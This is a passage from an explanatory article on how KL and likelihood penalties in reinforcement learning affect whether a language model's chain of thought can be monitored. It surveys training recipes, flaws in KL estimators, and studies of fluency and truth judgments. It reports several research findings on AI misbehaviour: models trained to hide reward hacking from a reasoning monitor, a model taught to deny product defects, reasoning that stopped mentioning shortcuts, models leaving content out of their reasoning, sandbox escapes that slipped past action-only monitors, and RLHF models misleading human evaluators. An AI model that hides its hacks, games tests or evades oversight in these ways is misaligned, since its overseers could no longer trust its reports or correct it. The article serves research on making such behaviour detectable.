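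$$r_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\left[\ln \pi(y_i \mid x, z_i) - \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(y_i \mid x, z_k)\right)\right]$$

Suppose n is four, and a program has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other three pieces of reasoning. The average is 0.275, so the bracket equals ln(0.8/0.275), or 1.07. If the program were equally probable after all four, the bracket would be zero. The calculation requires no labels or monitor, so there is no monitor for the model to learn to evade.

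On its own, this reward is as high for a private code as for a plain explanation, because both make the answer predictable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues add a limit on how far the answer may depart from what the reference model ρ would write after the same reasoning:

$$D_{\chi^2}\big(\pi(y \mid x,z)\,\|\,\rho(y \mid x,z)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose the reasoning is "I will write a general solution", and the reference model follows it with a hard-coded program 2% of the time. If a policy used this sentence as a code for hard-coding and hard-coded 90% of the time after it, the chi-squared divergence would be 39.5. Under a budget of 0.4, which Anwar and colleagues used for their coding experiment, the policy could hard-code after this sentence at most about 11% of the time.

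A fluency penalty would have no objection to that sentence at all. The difference is easiest to see if the KL divergence of a whole response is split in two, as in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026):

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(z,y \mid x)\|\rho(z,y \mid x)\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(z \mid x)\|\rho(z \mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x,z)\|\rho(y \mid x,z)\big)$$

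The first term on the right measures how far the reasoning has moved from the reference's usual reasoning, and penalising it keeps the reasoning natural. The second term measures how far the model has changed what it does after a given piece of reasoning. Anwar and colleagues limit a chi-squared version of the second term, which helps keep the meaning of the reasoning stable but leaves the model free to write reasoning that the reference rarely would.

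The limit also has gaps. If it applies to the average over prompts, a model could use the code from the example on one prompt in 100 and stay just within the limit. And because the reference is the model as it was at the start of this training, the limit discourages new codes but also helps preserve any code that the reference already uses.

### Results of the objective

In the coding experiment, the researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to pass two visible tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The model learned to write programs that passed the visible tests and failed a third, hidden one. They then trained this model further with the new objective, and with several variants for comparison. In the table, "detected" is the share of hacks that a fixed monitor caught from the reasoning alone.

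| Further training | Programs that hack | Programs that pass all tests | Hacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Objective with chi-squared limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Objective without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

The objective with the limit raised detection from 1.4% to 37.4% and false alarms by one percentage point. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in detection, because the model rewarded for length wrote reasoning of about the same length, and its hacks were almost as hard to detect as before.

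By these averages, the monitor would raise about 130 alarms per thousand programs from the model with the limit, about three quarters of them correct, and about 240 from the model without it, only a quarter of them correct. The monitor still missed fewer hacks from the model without the limit, about 50 per thousand programs compared with about 170, because that model hacked less often. But that model also solved fewer than half as many tasks.

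Most of the improvement came from a change in behaviour. When the researchers swapped reasoning between the old and new models, they found that the new model had mainly learned to write reasoning that the old one would already have followed with correct code. It had changed very little in how it turned a given piece of reasoning into a program. The objective doesn't favour this outcome over one in which the model keeps hacking but says so in its reasoning. Which one happens depends on what the reference model already tends to do and on what training can easily reach.

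The limit isn't always an advantage. In another test, a customer-support model had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects and obscure its reasons. Training with the limit reduced denials from 56% to 25% of cases with a defect, and raised the share of denials the monitor detected from 40% to 93%. Training without the limit eliminated denials. The limit may have preserved some denials by tying the model to a reference that was itself deceptive.

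The objective also made shortened reasoning more complete and understandable, as rated by an AI judge. Anwar and colleagues first trained the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS to reason more briefly, which saves computation but can leave out steps that a monitor needs. This lowered the judge's rating. On hard science questions, further training with the objective recovered 56% of the drop in the rating and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the drop. Simply rewarding longer reasoning did about as well in this experiment, so the recovery is weaker evidence for the objective than the coding results are.

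Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, object that the objective can also reward information unrelated to the property being monitored. They raise a separate problem with tests that add a hint to a prompt and check whether the monitor detects its influence. For example, a model might give the hinted answer 30% of the time without the hint and 60% with it, while the monitor flags 60% of the hinted answers. The model would have given some of those answers anyway, so the monitor's true detection rate for answers that the hint caused could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. The coding results above avoid this problem because a hidden test identifies the hacks directly.

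Anwar and colleagues caution that their method doesn't guarantee that people can read the reasoning or that a monitor will judge it correctly. It discourages private codes but doesn't rule them out. They haven't tested whether the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing any reasoning, which may leave a monitor with less to read.

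## What published training recipes and released models show

Developers now train most reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and code. Many published recipes weaken or omit the KL penalty. These recipes and the resulting models' written reasoning show what happens to likelihood constraints in training runs far larger than the controlled experiments.

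### Who still uses the penalty

DeepSeek published an unusually detailed training recipe for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. It used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the first stage of reinforcement learning used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Each step covered 32 questions with 16 answers each, so the policy generated about 205,000 answers between replacements.

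With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, a correct answer worth one point outweighs a divergence of up to 1,000 nats. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the exact trade-off varies, but a penalty this weak guarantees almost nothing about rare events.

Long reasoning makes a strong penalty impractical if the training code sums the divergence over all tokens. R1's answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long. At 0.01 nats per token, an answer of that length would diverge from the reference by about 328 nats, and a coefficient of 0.1 would subtract about 33 points of reward.

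Other developers dropped the KL penalty. DAPO (2025), a widely copied recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits it, as do the recipes for Magistral, from the French company Mistral, and GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) also trained a coding model without it at the software company JetBrains. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, they write that large open systems have converged on omitting the penalty, citing Qwen3 and OLMo 3 as well as DAPO. But some developers still use it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a successor to R1 trained with the penalty. Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 and a small research model in NVIDIA's Nemotron family, both from 2025, were trained with a penalty measured against a reference model that changes during training.

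| Recipe | KL penalty | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Very weak, with a new reference every 400 steps | Gives the policy room to explore while keeping training stable |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kept, at a strength that depends on the subject | Some subjects, such as maths, do better with little or no penalty |
| Nemotron research model | Kept, with occasional resets of the reference | Stabilises long training, but a fixed reference would eventually stall it |
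| Kimi k1.5 | Kept, towards the policy at the start of each round | Limits how far one round of training moves the policy |
| DAPO | Dropped | A model that learns long reasoning has to move far from its starting point |
| Magistral | Dropped | The policy moves far away regardless, and running the reference model takes computation |
| GLM-4.5 | Dropped | None |
| Mellum 2 | Dropped | Other large open systems omit it |

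These reasons concern learning, stability and computation, not readable reasoning. They make sense when a fixed rule checks the answers, since Ackermann and colleagues found no benefit from the penalty in that case.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, notes that DeepSeek avoided learned reward models in large-scale reasoning training to prevent reward hacking. R1's last stage did use them, to make the model more helpful in general conversation. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the final 400 steps because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. In effect, it used early stopping where an older recipe would have used a KL penalty.

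The Mellum 2 results include a side effect that a KL penalty might reduce. The version of the model that answers without separate reasoning gave harmful responses to 8.4% of the requests in HarmBench, a safety test, before reinforcement learning and 23.1% afterwards. The training problems covered code, maths, tool use, instructions, reasoning and general knowledge, so nothing in the reward encouraged the model to keep refusing harmful requests. Kojic and colleagues did not repeat the run with a KL penalty, so it is unknown how much one would have helped.

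The same version also began to reason at length inside its answers, with many remarks like "wait" and "hmm". Kojic and colleagues responded with a penalty that lowered the reward for correct answers containing such words. Near the end of training, maths answers contained an average of 7.3 such words without the penalty and 0.6 with it. The rate per 1,000 characters fell less, from 0.75 to 0.21, which implies that the answers also shrank from roughly 9,700 characters to 2,900. The model therefore seems to have cut most of the reasoning itself, not just these words.

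### Why a moving reference stops bounding drift

A penalty for moving away from a recent copy of the policy limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually go. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million probability under the original model, and each phase of training may move the policy up to 1 nat from its current reference. The first phase can raise the event's probability to 9.5%. If the developers then make this policy the new reference and do the same after the next phase, the second phase can raise the probability to 68%, and the third can make the event certain by moving only 0.4 nats.

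No measurement in this example exceeds 1 nat, and the three phases add up to 2.4 nats, but the final policy is at least 13.8 nats from the original model. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so the sum over phases does not limit the total divergence. Ratio caps do combine predictably, by multiplying, so ten phases with a cap of 3 each give a total cap of 3^10, or 59,049.

Ackermann and colleagues show that, with a penalty instead of a budget, i rounds of training with a reset of the reference model between rounds have the same optimum as one round with a penalty i times weaker. A run of 4,000 steps with R1's settings has ten rounds, so if training reached the optimum in each, the effective coefficient relative to the original model would be 0.0001. The only guarantee that holds after any number of resets is that outputs with zero probability under the original model stay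 at zero, and a language model gives hardly any text a probability of exactly zero.

PPO and GRPO also limit each update by clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set factor at once. Mellum 2's setting allows an increase by a factor of 1.28 per step, which compounds in the same way to about 50 billion over the 100 steps of its reasoning version. R1's setting allowed an increase by a factor of 11 in one step.

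Developers can reset the reference and still measure how far the policy has moved in total. They only need to keep the original model and occasionally use it to score a sample of the policy's outputs.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

Training programs estimate the KL divergence from the tokens that the policy happens to write. For a sampled token, let s be the reference's probability divided by the policy's. John Schulman described three common estimators in 2020:

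$$k_1 = -\ln s, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln s)^2, \qquad k_3 = s - 1 - \ln s$$

The k1 and k3 estimators both give the exact KL divergence when averaged over the policy's own samples. Many developers prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. But training depends on the gradient, which determines how strongly the penalty pushes the policy back, and an estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. This can happen when a program puts the estimate directly into the loss (the quantity that training minimises) and differentiates it at the sampled tokens, because that calculation leaves out how a change in the policy changes which tokens it samples.

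In the example from the first section, the policy gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the reference gives each 0.5. The last column shows how fast the penalty appears to rise as the first answer becomes more probable.

| Quantity | Value at the first answer | Value at the second answer | Average | Push back towards the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True KL divergence | | | 0.37 | 2.2 |
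| k1 in the loss | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.29 | 2.2 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 4.4 |

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) proves that, in general, the gradient of k1 averages to zero when k1 is in the loss, so putting it there adds noise but, on average, no penalty. Subtracting k1 from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, gives the correct gradient. k3, which GRPO puts in the loss, gives a biased gradient whether it is in the loss or the reward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that k2 gives the correct gradient when the samples come from the current policy, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence. Its method combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2.

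The bias matters most when a token is likely under the reference but very unlikely under the policy. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.001, the gradient of k3 has a coefficient of about 499, compared with 6.2 for k2. DeepSeek met this problem because its training samples came from a slightly older policy, which could still produce tokens that had become very unlikely under the current one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* explains that the resulting huge, noisy updates made training unstable and the samples worse. DeepSeek corrected this by multiplying k3 by the current policy's probability for the token divided by the older policy's. The average then equals the true divergence for every setting of the policy's weights, so its gradient is correct too.

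*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports a similar instability in diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. In its tests on Sudoku puzzles, the choice among the three estimators determined whether training was stable, and the paper adopted k2 for this reason.

A published KL coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which estimator the developers used and where they applied the penalty. A team that put k1 in the loss could honestly report a KL penalty, find that changing its weight made little difference, and conclude that the penalty is useless.

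### Rewards for staying in one language

Before R1, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples of reasoning. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with training on examples, and added a reward for keeping to the target language:

$$\text{language reward} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

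If reasoning should be in English and 900 of its 1,000 words are, the reward is 0.9. When a correct answer is worth one point, replacing another 100 English words with Chinese increases the expected total reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that rewarding the model for keeping its reasoning in one language slightly lowered performance and made the reasoning more readable, which people preferred. A weak KL penalty was active in the same stage, so at that strength it evidently was not enough to keep the reasoning in one language. The small loss is some evidence against Sullivan and Koller's worry that making reasoning readable must greatly reduce performance, but it comes from one model and concerns only the easiest part of readability to measure.

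Mistral took a similar approach with Magistral, again without a KL penalty. It translated a tenth of its English problems into other languages and gave a bonus of 0.1 when a classifier found that the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. Such rewards are much less demanding than a fluency penalty, since DeepSeek's formula would give the maximum score to a random list of English words.

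### Unreadable reasoning in released models

R1 still wrote unreadable passages after this training. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* covered 14 models and found that reasoning became less legible on harder questions. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its less legible attempts were about as likely to be correct as the others. But accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed the illegible passages, which is hard to reconcile with that result. Perhaps the models use some of the content in those passages but don't need it to be illegible.

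Unreadable reasoning can also consist of ordinary words. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published extracts from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, which repeatedly used words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "illusions" in senses that were hard to make out. A language reward would not detect this, but a fluency penalty would, because the words are improbable in those places.

These observations can't show whether the missing KL penalty makes reasoning illegible. R1 had a weak penalty and still wrote illegible passages. Claude models wrote more legible reasoning, but Anthropic has not published a full training recipe for them. The models also differ in their pretraining data, worked examples, rewards and length of training. For example, the reasoning version of Mellum 2 was trained on about 167 billion tokens of supervised data, followed by only 100 steps of reinforcement learning.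 If its reasoning is readable, the supervised examples and the short reinforcement learning run might explain that, and a penalty could still help in a longer run. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without a KL penalty towards a fixed reference, using a correct estimator, until the unpenalised model's reasoning became hard to read.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, written by researchers from several competing laboratories, warns that models' reasoning may drift away from readable language as training relies less on human data. In RLHF, nearly all the pressure on a model came from data that people had written or judged, whereas readable reasoning now depends on habits the model acquired in pretraining. The paper suggests that developers might return to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning becomes harder to monitor during training. It also warns that if people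 see the reasoning when they rate answers, their ratings can shape it even though no reward applies to it directly.

In March 2026, OpenAI found its models' reasoning generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that more intelligent models would be harder to monitor. It examined models' ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning and their ability to control what their written reasoning contains, both of which can make that reasoning less informative. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining, which means they predicted text better, were better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could make models better at controlling their written reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect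 proxies for how hard a model is to monitor.

The UK institute's tests gave similar results. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI summarises the report in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any steps, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

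In AISI's tests, recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they found this hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use. Such an ability can go unnoticed for a while. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than the current models at controlling its reasoning, but the test did not exist when Google released the model.

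A model can have both abilities and still reason fluently, so a likelihood constraint would do little about them. Monitoring only a model's actions can't easily replace reading its reasoning. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without setting off an actions-only monitor, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs.

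### A penalty that reached the reasoning by accident

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. A shortcut here is a form of reward hacking, in which the model satisfies the grader without properly doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which come from a small run that was not part of any released model.

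During training, features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, while words in the reasoning that refer to hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

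The figures also show that counting words can be misleading. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and 126 at the end. The number of hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the words would have seen a 61% improvement while hacking became more common.

This targeted reasoning about shortcuts, however probable the wording, so it was not a likelihood penalty. It still shows that training can change how a model describes its behaviour without improving the behaviour. A KL penalty creates similar pressure when the reference model rarely admits to cheating. For example, UK AISI found that the penalty made its Olmo model write about honest solutions before using an exploit.

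Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly advises developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) not to train reasoning to "look nice", all else equal. DeepSeek's language reward and a fluency penalty both go against this advice, though they train for readable wording rather than innocent content.

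How strongly a KL penalty discourages candour depends on the penalty's coefficient and on how much the candour raises the reward. Suppose the policy always writes a sentence admitting to a shortcut, and the reference model gives that sentence a probability of e⁻²⁰. The sentence then adds 20 nats to the KL divergence. With a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty is two points, which is more than the reward for a correct answer. With R1's coefficient of 0.001, the penalty is 0.02 points, which the reward easily outweighs if the sentence helps the model reach the answer. If the model can take the shortcut just as well without writing the sentence, even a 0.02-point penalty is an incentive to leave it out.

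## Studies of whether readers and AI judges take fluent text for true text

Keeping text natural could do harm if natural wording makes readers less critical. Psychologists have long studied whether people take a statement to be true because it is easy to process, an ease they call processing fluency. Fluency depends on the typeface and on what the reader has seen before, whereas likelihood depends only on the words and the reference model, so most of this research is indirect evidence about likelihood constraints.

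### Ease of processing and judged truth

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 students statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue. The students judged the easily read statements true more often than the others, which they judged true at a rate no different from chance.

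Later work casts doubt on the effect of colour. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true any more often. Its meta-analysis of these and previously published studies suggests that the effect is less robust than psychologists had thought.

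Familiar content raises truth ratings more than high contrast does. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) varied both. People first read a set of trivia statements, then rated the truth of new statements and of paraphrases of the old ones on a six-point scale. Familiar content raised the average rating by 0.43 points in one experiment and 0.82 in the other, while high contrast raised it by 0.10 and 0.24.

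Repetition makes statements seem truer, and this effect is among the best studied in the field. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects, a sign that some null results had gone unpublished. After correcting for this, they estimate that repetition raises judged truth by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings are normally distributed, a random rating of a repeated statement is higher than a random rating of a new one about 60% of the time. Earlier studies had found the effect even in people who knew the relevant facts or were paid for accuracy, but not reliably for extremely implausible statements. Explicitly labelling a statement as false eliminated the effect.

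Psychologists disagree about why repeated statements seem truer. Repetition may make a statement easier to process, or it may strengthen the links in memory between the things the statement mentions.

Zhang and Schwarz (2020) studied the closest human parallel to likelihood in *Truth from familiar turns of phrase*. In about six billion words of news text, they found that "more than" tends to come before large numbers and "less than" before small ones, a pattern that a language model trained on such text would also learn. They then tested whether people are more likely to believe claims that follow this pattern.

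To separate the effect of wording from what people already believed, researchers first asked 29 people to estimate percentages and built each claim around the median estimate. If the median estimate is that gas makes up 80% of the solar system's mass, about half of people should agree that the share is more than 80%, and half that it is less. Another 329 people judged eight such claims.

| Claim | Usual pairing | Unusual pairing |
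|---|---|---|
| Large number | "More than": 74% judged it true | "Less than": 52% |
| Small number | "Less than": 71% | "More than": 52% |

The usual wording gained about 20 percentage points, even though "more than 80%" is a riskier claim than "less than 80%" because it covers a narrower range. Acceptance of the two opposite claims also adds up to well over 100%, which fits the argument in the review *Judging Truth* that people tend to accept claims because most claims they encounter are true.

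In a further experiment, Zhang and Schwarz took the numbers from participants' own postcodes and told half of the participants they had done so. The preference for usual pairings was about as strong among those who knew the number was arbitrary. However, this experiment controlled less well for belief, because most people would expect fewer than 23% of tax returns to be audited, whatever the wording.

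The effect was measured on only eight claims, so its size is uncertain. But it suggests that a text can gain some credibility just by following common patterns of wording, which a likelihood constraint encourages.

### AI judges and low perplexity

Language models used as judges tend to favour their own answers. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that they do so because a model's own text has low perplexity under that model.

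Wataoka and colleagues used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question. For six open models used as judges, they calculated the perplexity of each answer under the judge. Most of the judges favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. For most judges, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer. They concluded that a judge's preference for its own answers is really a preference for familiar text.

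Perplexities were unavailable for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference in the study. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The study measures bias as the difference between these rates, 0.52.

That measure mixes bias with the quality of the answers. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs (88%), and GPT-4 chose its own only slightly more often, in 2,012 (90%). A judge that ignored the text and picked GPT-4's answer at random 88% of the time would get a bias of 0.75. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes the same general criticism of earlier work and proposes comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted judgments of those answers.

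More recent evidence suggests that perplexity only partly explains a judge's preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined a judge that compared answers in different languages. The correlation between its preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer if the other answer was in Chinese.

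Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reduced the effect of differences in quality by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a test. They counted how often each judge wrongly passed outputs that failed a criterion. On instructions like the one about commas, 11 of 12 judges did this more often for their own outputs than for those of unrelated models, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On code, most judges clearly favoured their own outputs, and GPT-5 wrongly passed its own 20 times as often as those of unrelated models.

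Self-preference needn't come from familiar wording. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program may misunderstand it again when judging the program. Either cause could be a problem when a developer uses one model to monitor another from the same family. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

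### Why likely text can be false

A reference model learns how often people write something, whether or not it is true. Suppose that when people write about cracking knuckles, 60% say it causes arthritis and 30% say it is harmless. The training objective rewards accurate prediction, so the ideal model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, even if its training data also contains the medical evidence against the myth. A policy that always gives the true answer has a KL divergence of 1.2 nats from the reference on this question, compared with 0.5 nats for one that always repeats the myth.

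TruthfulQA (Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family, presumably because they were better at imitating what people write. To make the test hard, Lin and colleagues removed many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, so the score doesn't show how often models repeated falsehoods in ordinary use.

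Training after the imitation stage has since improved models' answers. OpenAI reported in 2022 that models trained with human feedback gave truthful and informative answers to these questions about twice as often as GPT-3. In 2023, it reported that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before such training and much better afterwards. Current scores are harder to interpret because the questions and answers have been public for five years and may be in the training data.

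A penalty for departing from the reference model favours popular errors if that model has only learned to predict human text, but it may preserve some of the corrections made by further training if the reference is a copy saved afterwards.

Excuses and polite evasions are a harder case, because the training data may contain no fact that could correct them. Suppose 20% of emails about a missed deadline blame an unexpected delay, and 2% admit that the writer forgot. A model trained on these emails gives the excuse ten times the probability of the admission, a difference of 2.3 nats. That probability depends only on the preceding words, so it is the same whether or not there was a delay. "I checked the figures" is likewise a likely sentence in a report, even if the model that wrote the report checked nothing. A false description of activations, or a plan for an honest solution followed by an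 exploit, can also have high probability for this reason.

### Wrong answers that convinced people

Human feedback can correct popular errors only if the people who give it recognise them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people do so when they have little time. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew how to program had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

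Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with one of two reward models, one learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because the evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Increase in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
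|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models were hardly more accurate after training than before. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a different mix of problems. The evaluators also spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the outputs from before training.

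Smoother text was part of the reason. The question-answering model had invented evidence before training too, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, which revealed the error. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing, and the arguments contradicted themselves less often. But text can also mislead people when it is hard to read. The programs became harder to read after training, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs now often passed.

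Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs made the original paper's training unrealistic. They found that the code for the question-answering task cut each story to about 480 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the story. Training therefore had little way to reward correct arguments, though it could still reward convincing ones.

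They repeated the training with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer Llama model and reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but reintroduced the problem of missing information, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories accounted for most of the gain. They also found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

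Wen and colleagues responded that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators often can't check everything. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. They accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

The human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the reward model can check the answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness in one of their own experiments, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The risk is therefore greatest on tasks where the grader has to rely on how an answer sounds.

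### Likelihood as evidence of correctness

*The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (2010) argues from Bayes' theorem that fluency is a reliable cue to truth if most of the statements a person has encountered are true. For example, if 80% of the claims someone has read were true, a claim that feels easy to read because they have read it before has about an 80% chance of being true.

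This reasoning assumes that the claim wasn't selected for its fluency, but training can select for fluency. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, nonsensical evidence was a useful warning sign before training. After training there was less of it, although the answers were no more accurate. Similarly, gibberish in a prompt is good evidence of an attack until attackers learn to write fluently. Unusual wording deserves a closer look, but its absence is weak evidence of honesty when training has discouraged it or an attacker has had a reason to remove it.

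A model's probabilities can be more informative when they measure its confidence in an answer. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, meaning that answers given a probability of 80% were correct about 80% of the time. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was also well calibrated before training on human feedback, but less so afterwards. The probabilities of a frozen copy from before that training may therefore indicate correctness better than the final model's.

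In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to pick a letter, so wording has almost no influence on the score. In free text, the probability of a sentence combines confidence in the answer with the choice of words. Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital as follows:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.5 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.3 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.1 |
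| "Sydney" | 0.1 |

The last two replies have the same likelihood, but the model's confidence is 90% in Canberra and 10% in Sydney. A fluency penalty uses the probability of a single reply, whereas confidence is the total probability of all replies with the same meaning.

Fazio and Watson, in *The impact of speech disfluencies on the believability and recall of sentences*, found that hesitations affected whether listeners judged a sentence true. Their second experiment suggests that listeners may have been reasoning about how certain the speaker was, rather than reacting to how hard the sentence was to process. A language model's fluency is a poor guide to its certainty, because the model can write a guess as smoothly as a fact.

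In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford published a method that estimates a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers. It samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups. A wide spread suggests that the model is making something up, and this measure predicted errors better than a similar one that treated every wording as a different answer. But the method can't detect errors the model makes consistently. If a model has learned that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, it may give that answer in every sample, with high confidence and in natural English.
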